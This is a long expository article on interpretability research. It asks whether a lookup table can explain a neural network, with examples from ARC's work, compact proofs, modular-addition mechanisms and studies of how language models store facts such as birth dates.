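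The next network ARC describes has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC already considered case-by-case checking alone inadequate here, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. It thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure.

ARC hasn't managed to explain a network with 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Each of its 16 neurons can be active or inactive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns. Many of these can never occur, but an explanation no longer than the network's weights, at 32 bits each, would have room for fewer than 14,000 one-bit checks.

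ARC found meaningful neurons in this network. One holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others depend on the largest number when some earlier position is left out, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and it couldn't use what it knew to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

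This standard differs from Google DeepMind's, which was whether the intermediate states mean anything to a person. ARC is satisfied with its account of the ten-weight network, whose wedges have no particular meaning, but not with its account of the 432-weight network, where five of the neurons do have one. The standard is also very demanding. ARC could not meet it for the 432-weight network, and Pythia 2.8B, the model in the athlete experiments, has about 6.5 million times as many weights.

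### Applying the test to birth dates and weekdays

Suppose a network gives the right date of birth for 10,000 people, whose dates are spread at random over the twentieth century. A table of the dates takes about 151,600 bits, and training had to supply about the same amount, because knowing one date doesn't help to predict another. Since the table's length matches the amount of optimisation in training, ARC's test gives no reason to look for a shorter explanation. At 16 bits per weight, the network would need nearly 9,500 weights just to store the dates.

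Real birth dates are less random than this, and a rule of thumb is worth adding to the table if it saves more bits than it takes to state. A rule that takes 500 bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per person would save 1,000 bits over 10,000 people. For 1,000 people it would save only 100 bits, so adding it would make the whole description longer. The best explanation of a real network may well be a few rules and a table of whatever the rules don't determine.

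ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which sets out the aim of estimating a network's behaviour at least as well as random sampling does, gives an example of such a mixture. A circuit has 100 inputs and outputs 1 for 49 per cent of their combinations. If the outputs were like independent coin tosses, the average over 2^100 combinations would be far closer to 50 per cent, so the gap needs an explanation. The explanation is that only the first ten inputs affect the output. Those inputs have 1,024 combinations, of which about 502 give a 1, and chance alone would often produce a count that far from the expected 512. ARC regards the exact figure, 49 rather than some other number near 50, as unexplainable randomness that can only be found by checking the 1,024 cases.

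A hypothetical network has 500 weights of 16 bits each and gives the correct weekday for every date in the century. The table takes about 102,500 bits. The weights hold only 8,000 bits, so training supplied at most that many, and the table is nearly 13 times the limit.

The weights, together with a short program to run them, are a much shorter description of the table. Nobody could learn much by reading them, but because they are so short, the 36,525 correct answers cannot be 36,525 separate coincidences. If the no-coincidence principle holds, there is an explanation, at most 8,000 bits long, of how the network gets the weekdays right. We can conclude this without knowing the calendar rule. That rule is shorter still, but it would explain the network only if the network used it.

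The limit can rule out a table, but it can't show that a table is the best explanation. A weekday network with 10,000 weights would have room for 160,000 bits, which is more than the table needs, so the limit would not rule out the table even though a short rule exists. Language models have far more room, and a table of 1,500 athletes' sports would take up only a tiny part of it. To apply the test to a language model, researchers would have to know how much of the optimisation went into learning the athletes' sports, which they can't tell from the number of weights.

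### Minimum description length and real patterns

The idea of judging an account by its length is much older than ARC. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle of minimum description length, which chooses the model H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data with the model's help. The total is larger than necessary if the model is so simple that it leaves many exceptions to list, or so elaborate that stating its details takes more bits than they save. ARC points out that its own total resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each adjustable number in a model to a measure of how surprising the data are under that model.

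Minimum description length selects a model for data, whereas surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a network that already exists. The shortest model for the logic circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes only a few bits. It describes the outputs perfectly but does not explain why this particular circuit produces them, and the explanation that does takes 23 bits.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, a record of every point. The pattern is real even if nobody can find that description. Dennett's main interest was whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of predicting what people do.

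Dennett gives the example of a picture of black and white stripes made of 900 dots, with varying amounts of random noise. The bit map takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are the wrong colour, identifying them takes about 73 bits, so describing the stripes and listing the exceptions is much shorter than the bit map. With 25 per cent wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the stripes saves space only if the description takes fewer than 170 bits. With 50 per cent wrong, the exceptions take the full 900 bits and there is no pattern left. Tasks that combine memorisation with rules of thumb fall within this range, and pure memorisation is at the 50 per cent end.

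By this criterion, the weekday table contains a real pattern, while a list of random birth dates almost certainly doesn't. ARC adds the claim that a list without a pattern can explain something, which Dennett's criterion doesn't imply. Dennett also accepted that two people might see different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more exceptions, and predict equally well. Similarly, two quite different explanations of a network could have the same total surprise.

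The overview by the researcher at ARC discusses sophistication, a measure that separates the pattern in a string from the noise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which is high for a random string even though there is hardly anything to understand about one. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member, so it measures only the pattern. For 10,000 random birth dates, the complexity is about 151,600 bits, but the sophistication is tiny, because "10,000 dates from the twentieth century" covers everything except which dates they are. This makes it easier to accept a table as the explanation, since its many bits contain no further structure.

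A short description isn't always useful, though. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can in principle be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But getting AlphaZero from this description would require repeating all of its training. The same overview suggests that a useful account might need a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run.

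### Whether anyone can know that nothing shorter exists

ARC accepts a table if no explanation has a lower total, but in general nobody can prove that none does. The difficulty is clearest with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a table's shortest description. Suppose a program could compute this length for any table. A slightly longer program could then go through all possible tables in order and print the first one whose shortest description is over a million bits. But this second program would itself be a description of that table, and might be only a few thousand bits long. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute the length for every table. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that proofs are limited in a similar way. For any consistent set of axioms, there is some length beyond which nobody can prove from them that a particular string has no shorter description.

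The ARC overview notes that the length of the shortest program becomes computable if we consider only programs that finish within a fixed time. But the obvious method is to try every program, which is infeasible for all but the smallest tables.

Pseudorandom data are a practical example of the problem. Suppose someone made up 10,000 birth dates with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short key into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. If the key has 128 bits, the generator and key together might take a few thousand bits. Anyone who didn't know the key would find no pattern and think the list needed 151,600 bits.

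Even so, the table could be the right explanation of a network that had memorised these dates. Training would have fitted the dates one by one, using about 151,600 bits, and the generator would not be in the weights. The generator explains where the dates came from, but not how the network learned to give them correctly. A shorter description of the data therefore rules out the table as an explanation only if it also helps to explain the network.

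The objection is more serious when the network could have learned a rule. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses one such case, in which Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to work out a secret labelling function from a transformer trained on it. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn didn't find pseudocode for the function, but made a strong case that finding it would not be tractable. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk. Concluding from the failed search that no function existed would have been wrong, since one had generated the labels. That doesn't settle whether the network had learned that function or some other way of producing the labels.

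ARC replies that its explanations are not proofs and are open to revision. It is hard to prove that something has no structure, so ARC assumes there is none until someone points some out, and then changes its estimate. Mathematicians reason about π this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess when no pattern is known. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

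The logic circuit shows how such revisions work. Someone who knew only that the last gate was an OR would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE for 75 per cent of inputs. Learning the pattern of NOT gates would raise the estimate to about 78 per cent, and learning the pattern of AND and OR gates would raise it to 100 per cent. The earlier estimates were wrong, though reasonable given what was known.

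This is a sensible reply, but it means that a table is only provisionally valid, and our confidence in it should depend on how thoroughly people have searched for something shorter. Google DeepMind's search in the athlete experiments, for instance, was fairly narrow. The case for a table is much stronger when researchers generate the data themselves. If they choose labels by tossing coins, the counting argument shows that a much shorter description of the labels almost certainly doesn't exist.

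A network could also contain a rule that is impossible to detect. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone rewrote a weekday network this way, it would still follow the calendar rule, but a researcher examining its weights would find nothing better than the table.

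ARC plans to avoid this by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. The plan is at an early stage. The ARC researcher admits that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

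## The view that a table records behaviour without explaining it

ARC accepts a table as an explanation when nobody has found anything shorter. Other researchers would reject the table even then, because it leaves out how the network arrives at its answers.

This view is easiest to test on networks small enough that researchers can check every input and work out the mechanism. They can then measure how much they gain by knowing the mechanism.

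### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues compared the size of a lookup table with that of their 151 small transformers, which pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each of the table's 16,777,216 answers takes 6 bits, since it can be any of 64 numbers, so the table takes about 100.7 million bits. Each network has only 8,320 weights, or about 266,000 bits at 32 bits per weight, so the table is nearly 380 times as large. The networks can't have learned the table row by row, because training used only 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 per cent of those possible.

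Gross and colleagues turned what they knew about the networks into proofs, using 102 proof strategies that they applied to all 151 networks. Each proof starts from a network's weights and guarantees that the network is right on at least a certain share of all lists. This share is the proof's bound, and researchers call a bound vacuous if it is too low to be useful. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

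The simplest proof uses brute force. It runs the network on every possible list and counts the correct answers, which amounts to writing out the table. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention layer takes a weighted average of contributions from the four positions. In the list 7, 23, 50, 12, the numbers 7 and 23 might pull the network towards a wrong answer. But together they can do no more harm than the worse of the two would do if it filled both positions. So the researchers can skip this list and check simpler ones, such as 7, 7, 50, 12 and 23, 23, 50, 12, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network outputs 50 for all the simpler lists, it must also output 50 for the original. The researchers therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four, and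 the number of checks grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

The sub-cubic proofs don't even check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the further finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. This lets the researchers group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful of them each time.

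Gross and colleagues also counted each proof's unexplained dimensions, the values that someone would still have to read off the network if the proof's account of its structure were correct. Brute force leaves 2^30 of them, because the network gives 64 scores for each of the 2^24 lists. The cubic proof replaces the table of all these scores with five smaller tables that have 12,800 entries in all, or roughly 2^14. They record, for example, how much attention each number receives and how much it adds to each score.

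| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The difference in operations grows with the length of the list. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. For the same networks, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

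These results support the claim that someone can list everything a network does without understanding it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call evaluating an MLP layer on every input a "null interpretation providing zero understanding" of how the layer works.

However, the sub-cubic proof still leaves about 8,000 unexplained dimensions, nearly as many as the network has weights. A copy of the weights is already a far shorter description than the table, but nobody can determine the network's accuracy from it without running the network on every list. Here, the mechanism mainly makes it quicker to draw a conclusion about the network's behaviour from its weights. Description length alone does not measure this benefit.

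### What shorter proofs lose

The same results also give defenders of the table an argument. Brute force gives the tightest bound, and every shorter proof guarantees less.

Much of the loss comes from assuming the worst about each part of the network separately. Suppose two parts add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the same input number. When that number is 10, one part adds 0 and the other adds 5. When it is 20, they add 5 and 0. The total is 5 either way, but someone who takes the lowest value for each part gets 0, because they have assumed that the number is 10 and 20 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9 per cent accuracy instead of 70.2.

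Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues say this is because any inexact simplification of a network loses something. Among proofs of the same kind, however, the bound was tighter when the simplification was closer to the real network. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

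Gross and colleagues describe a harder problem, which they call structureless error. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. One pattern in the product, which tracks the size of each number, is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that pattern introduces little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. The real errors mostly don't combine this way, but nobody had an explanation short enough to use in a proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases none exists.

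Even a network that follows a simple two-step rule may have details that researchers can compute but not summarise. As one remedy, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. ARC favours this approach.

Yip and colleagues later met the same difficulty in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Their account of the MLP layer was off by only 3 to 5 per cent, but the tightest bound on the error they could prove without running every input was 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the part of the layer.

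Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 pairs. Checking every pair by brute force took 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks' average accuracy was 100 per cent. A proof based on the researchers' own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but almost nothing for about half. A proof based on an earlier explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them.

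Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their proof had failed and found that many did not work the way the researchers had described. The tables did not show this, because all the networks gave practically the same answers. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and a poor choice can ruin the bound even when the explanation is good.

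Nobody has yet made these proofs work for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a possible way to generate them automatically with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activity of several layers at once as a combination of shared features. The method gives useful bounds only for a single MLP layer of a small story-writing model. One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of their combined effect, though a change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80 per cent with a modest loss of accuracy. Facts stored in superposition also share neurons, so they would probably be hard to handle with this method.

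### One table, several mechanisms

Wu and colleagues' networks illustrate another objection to tables: different mechanisms can produce the same table. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks on the same task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59.

Both mechanisms place each number t on a circle at an angle of wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that varies between circles.

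The Clock mechanism adds the angles of the two numbers a and b, much as someone adds hours on a clock face. To do this, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Attention makes this multiplication possible. Each candidate answer c then receives a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The Pizza mechanism finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies either halfway between the two angles or in exactly the opposite direction, and doubling its angle gives wa + wb in both cases. An MLP layer can approximate this doubling with absolute values, so the network doesn't need to multiply its inputs. The score for c is proportional to

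|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, creates a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs with a single circle and for every pair with all six.

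Clock and Pizza networks can both reach perfect accuracy, and when they do, they share the same table of 59 × 59 = 3,481 answers. The mechanism a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how far the attention layer could depart from giving every position equal weight. Networks with more freedom tended to learn the Clock, and those with less tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed more of this freedom to learn the Clock.

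A larger table that listed the score of every candidate answer for every pair, 205,379 scores in all, would reveal part of the difference. A reader could check whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, which it does in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues use this as their main test. But their other test measures how the scores respond to tiny changes in the vectors that represent a and b, and no table of whole-number inputs contains that information. The objection is therefore strongest against a table that lists only final answers.

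Later studies make it less clear that these are two separate mechanisms. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP layer in a Pizza network adds up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron, to approximate an integral that gives the doubled angle. They also found that the Clock formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the network's overall scores, while the Pizza formula accounts for 86 per cent. Weaker signals at twice the main frequency compensate for the Pizza's weakness when the midpoint is near the centre.

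*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both mechanisms as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. Each cluster of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the final scores combine the clusters' contributions. Whether networks with the same table use two mechanisms or one therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

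In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report a more awkward result for critics of tables. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The table for XOR has four rows. A logic circuit can compute it in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

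Méloux and colleagues searched for every part of the network that could do the task by itself, and found 85. They then tried to match each neuron in these parts to a step in a logical formula. On average, each part allowed about 536 consistent interpretations, making 45,543 in total. They also started with two formulas and looked for neurons whose activity matched the steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

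Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one.

If a table is inadequate because many mechanisms fit it, a circuit seems inadequate for the same reason, since many circuits fit the network, while the table is at least unique. However, these networks are tiny, and XOR has so few inputs that it does little to constrain the interpretation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four functions. Some of the interpretations also differ only in where they place the same formula.

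Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough for it to predict what the network will do and how it will respond to changes. Even by this looser standard, a mechanism offers something that a table lacks, since each of the 159 matches indicates what would happen if someone altered a neuron and the XOR table does not.

### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers discussed lookup tables as an account of the mind long before anyone trained a language model. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour without any reasoning. Its programmers list every conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints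 the reply that comes next.

Nobody could build this machine, because even with only 30 characters to type, there would be about 10^1477 possible exchanges 1,000 characters long. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the theory that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave intelligently. The machine would have this capacity, yet Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

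Block's argument is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from behaviour alone. But it doesn't show that a table can never explain anything, because in his machine the table is the mechanism. Someone who says that the machine searches a stored list and prints the next reply has correctly explained how it works.

A table describes the answers a machine gives. Saying that the machine looks them up is a further claim about its mechanism, and that claim could be false. It would be false of a network that works out weekdays by the calendar rule, even though the weekday table describes that network perfectly. It is probably true, in a loose sense, of a network that gives 10,000 birth dates, because there is no known rule for it to use.

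Yetman uses a similar distinction to ask whether language models rely entirely on memorisation and lookup, or also use internal representations of their subject matter, from which they can work out answers they never stored. Yetman argues that representations help drive the models' behaviour. This claim is about language models in general, and is compatible with a model storing some facts one by one.

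By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, the birth-date table clearly fails by giving no causal mechanism. They favour compact proofs for judging explanations because the proofs test several qualities together. A more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. They also say a non-vacuous bound generally requires a causal explanation. Brute force is an exception, since it gives a perfect bound without one, so the claim makes sense only for proofs that take less computation than running every input. This exception hardly matters for tasks with enormous numbers of inputs. But a computer can run 10,000 names through a network very quickly, so anyone who only wants to check the network's birth dates has little practical need to know its mechanism.

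### When a missing mechanism matters

Defenders of the table can reply that the complaint about a missing mechanism is justified only where a network has a mechanism more informative than the table. It is justified for the networks that pick the largest number and those that add numbers on a circle, because both have such a mechanism.

In a trivial sense, every network has a mechanism, namely the full sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. Written out for a name and a birth date, this sequence would show every causal step, but it would be much longer than the table and no easier to understand. The critic wants an account of the mechanism that people can use, and Google DeepMind argues that pure memorisation allows no such account.

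The experiments with compact proofs, circles and XOR do not test this argument, because every task in them follows a short rule. They show that describing a network as a table can leave out a mechanism worth knowing, which Google DeepMind never denied, but they give no direct evidence that a network trained on arbitrary facts contains such a mechanism.

Proof length, however, suggests what such evidence could look like. Suppose a network matches 10,000 names to random birth dates and has 9,500 weights, about the fewest that could store the dates. A brute-force proof uses every weight for every name, so it takes about 95 million multiplications. Any proof has to read all the dates, but reading each date and each weight once takes fewer than 20,000 steps. Yip and colleagues treat a total of this kind as the theoretical minimum for a proof about an MLP layer. That leaves room for a proof nearly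 5,000 times shorter than brute force, even though the list of dates can't be shortened.

A proof close to that length would have to exploit the way the network organises its facts, so it would show that the mechanism adds something beyond the table even in a case of pure memorisation. If researchers searched hard and found no proof that took much less computation than running the network on every name, that would support Google DeepMind's view, though it wouldn't prove it.

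Structureless error would probably make a short proof hard to find. Suppose the network stores its facts in superposition, and each of the other 9,999 facts disturbs an answer by 0.2 per cent of the correct signal. If the disturbances are equally likely to help or to harm, they will typically add up to about 20 per cent of the signal, and the answer will survive. If they all pushed the wrong way, they would add up to 20 times the signal. A proof that doesn't check each name must rule out this worst case to guarantee anything. It would need some regularity in how the facts overlap, and whether there is one depends on how trained networks arrange the facts they store.

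## How language models represent memorised facts such as birth dates

Following a single query through a language model can show how trained networks arrange the facts they store. For example, the correct completion of the prompt "Karl Popper was born on" is the philosopher's date of birth, 28 July 1902. To produce it, the model has to combine the pieces of the name, find what its weights store about that person, and move the date, rather than his city or profession, to the position where it predicts the next word.

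Experiments on several models support this order of events, but most of the experiments tested facts about sports, countries or spouses. None of the studies described here traces how a model gets from a name to a full date of birth, so the best available evidence for some steps comes from other kinds of facts.

### Keys and values

In most language models, information passes only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Karl" can't reflect the "Popper" that follows. The whole name is first available at its last token. Attention in the early layers gathers the earlier parts of the name there, as Google DeepMind found with athletes' names, and MLP layers then add information about the person.

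Mor Geva and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers in 2023 by silencing them ten at a time. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a short review, reports that this reduced the rate at which the subject's attributes appeared in the vector at its name by about 88 per cent. Silencing the attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Together with the athlete experiments, this is good evidence that MLP layers supply the attributes. How the layers store them is less clear, and researchers have described it in two ways.

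One picture treats each neuron as a separate memory. An MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁x). If k₁, k₂ and so on are the rows of W₁, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the columns of W₂, the output is

σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + …

with one term for each neuron. In 2021, Geva and other colleagues proposed reading k as a key, which matches some pattern in the incoming vector, and v as the value that the neuron adds when the key matches. A neuron whose key matched only Popper could add facts about Popper.

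The other picture, which goes back to the 1970s, treats a whole matrix as the memory. To store pairs of vectors (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂) and so on, add up their outer products:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying M by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the product of k₁ with every other key is 0. The matrix can hold more pairs if the keys are only nearly at right angles, but the result then includes small amounts of the other values, which is the interference that comes with superposition. When researchers apply this picture to W₂, they treat a key as a pattern of activity over all the layer's neurons, so no single neuron has to be dedicated to Popper.

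Kevin Meng and colleagues based ROME, their method for editing facts, on this second picture. They first traced which internal vectors mattered for a fact, then changed a matrix in one MLP layer by adding a single outer product. The added term maps the subject's key to a different value while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. In one example, the edit makes the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

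About a year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing did not help identify the best layer to edit. An edit could succeed in a different layer from the one where tracing had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the original fact is stored, which is consistent with Nanda's doubts about ROME. The experiments support the claim that MLP layers supply attributes, but not that each fact has its own separate location.

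### A neuron for Barack Obama

More recent evidence suggests that some subjects do have something like an address. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that each respond to a single subject, such as a person or place. They call these entity cells, after the neuroscientists' idea of a "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

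They chose 200 well-known subjects, including 48 people, and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded z, each neuron's activity in standard deviations above or below its average on 399 generic prompts. They then scored every neuron by

(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The method therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to the subject whatever else the prompt contains. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate for that subject.

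The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. The method searched every layer, and 99 per cent of the candidates were in the first six.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected recall by multiplying the activity of the Obama neuron by −3. The model's recall score for facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a similar test, including 26 of the 48 people.

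Yona and colleagues also tried to retrieve facts without the subject's name. They took 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present and replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They then set the vector at X to an average over many subjects and activated a single subject's neuron. With the right neuron, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. With another subject's neuron, or with the average alone, the figure was 1.8 per cent. They chose the best activation strength separately for each subject, so the 63.3 per cent may be inflated.

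The Obama neuron is a microfeature that is very easy to interpret, although Google DeepMind's argument would lead one to expect a dense mixture. Switching it on makes the later layers behave roughly as they would if Obama's name were present, but those layers still have to produce his birth date or his spouse's name, since the neuron doesn't contain these answers. If the network is a lookup table, the neuron is more like a row's label than its contents.

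Qwen2.5-7B can't have a separate neuron for everyone it has information about. Each of its layers has about 19,000 neurons, so the first six have about 114,000 in total, and those are also needed for other computations. Some neurons in the published list are also shared between two subjects, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured activity at the end of the name, so these neurons may be responding partly to that word. But spelling can't be the whole explanation, because the same neuron ranked first for "FBI" and for the agency's full name, and the Paris neuron ranked first when the city's name was written in other scripts.

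The results carry over only partly to other models. A version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 subjects. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 40 candidates passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those passed the activation test. In OLMo 7B, 23 of 37 did.

The 200 subjects include Bertrand Russell, whose neuron passed the suppression test, but not Popper. Russell's neuron may help the model recall his birth date, 18 May 1872, but this is a conjecture, because none of the test questions that Yona and colleagues print is about a date.

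### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

By this stage, the vector at "Popper" probably holds a mixture of facts about him, such as his being a philosopher, his links to Vienna and London, and the dates of his birth and death. Only one of these is relevant to the prompt.

The model moves information about the subject to the last position mainly through attention. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, recall suffered. Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single matrix, plus a constant vector, could convert the subject's vector into the answer for a given relation. According to Kowshik and Feucht, this worked very well for some relations, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation, and poorly for others, such as a company's chief executive. So reading out the answer takes more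 than one linear step for at least some facts.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined the attention heads, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, the model used in the athlete experiments. Because the heads' outputs are added together, the researchers could calculate how much each head contributed directly to each answer's score and which words in the prompt that contribution came from.

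Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads draw on "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others draw on "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, regardless of the subject. A few heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. These invented scores illustrate how the contributions combine:

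| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that draw on "Colosseum" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that draw on "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On its own, the first group of heads would produce "Rome" and the second does not separate "Italy" from "Spain", but their combined output favours "Italy". The heads that draw on the subject aren't very selective. Some still raise the score for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

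Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern across a range of relations and found similar mechanisms in other models. But they wrote their examples by hand and kept only those where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens.

A date of birth poses a problem that examples such as sports and countries do not. Karl Popper was born in July and died in September. If attention heads that draw on his name raise the scores of both months, and heads that draw on "born on" raise the scores of all twelve, July and September end up with equal scores. The model also needs something that connects July with his birth. Heads that combine the subject with the relation might do this, but that is a guess.

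A full date also takes several tokens. Once the model has written "July", that word becomes part of the input for producing the rest of the date. This affects what the model can do with a stored date.

### Birth dates in invented biographies

Real names carry hints about birth dates, and a model may already have seen the exact question a researcher asks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing 100,000 people. They gave each person a unique name, a random birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject and an employer. They chose the dates from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which gives 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits per person. No attribute helped predict another, except that the city where each person worked depended on their employer.

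Researchers trained small language models from scratch on biographies of a group of people, then trained them further on questions about half of the group, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models with questions about the other half. A model that answered correctly had to be using the biography, since it had seen no questions about that person.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did better on questions about birth dates, answering 33 per cent correctly, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the date always coming straight after the name. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, average accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

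They used probes to find out why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict a person's employer until the token just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that came earlier in the biography, including the birth date and the university, rather than to the person. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could predict all the attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

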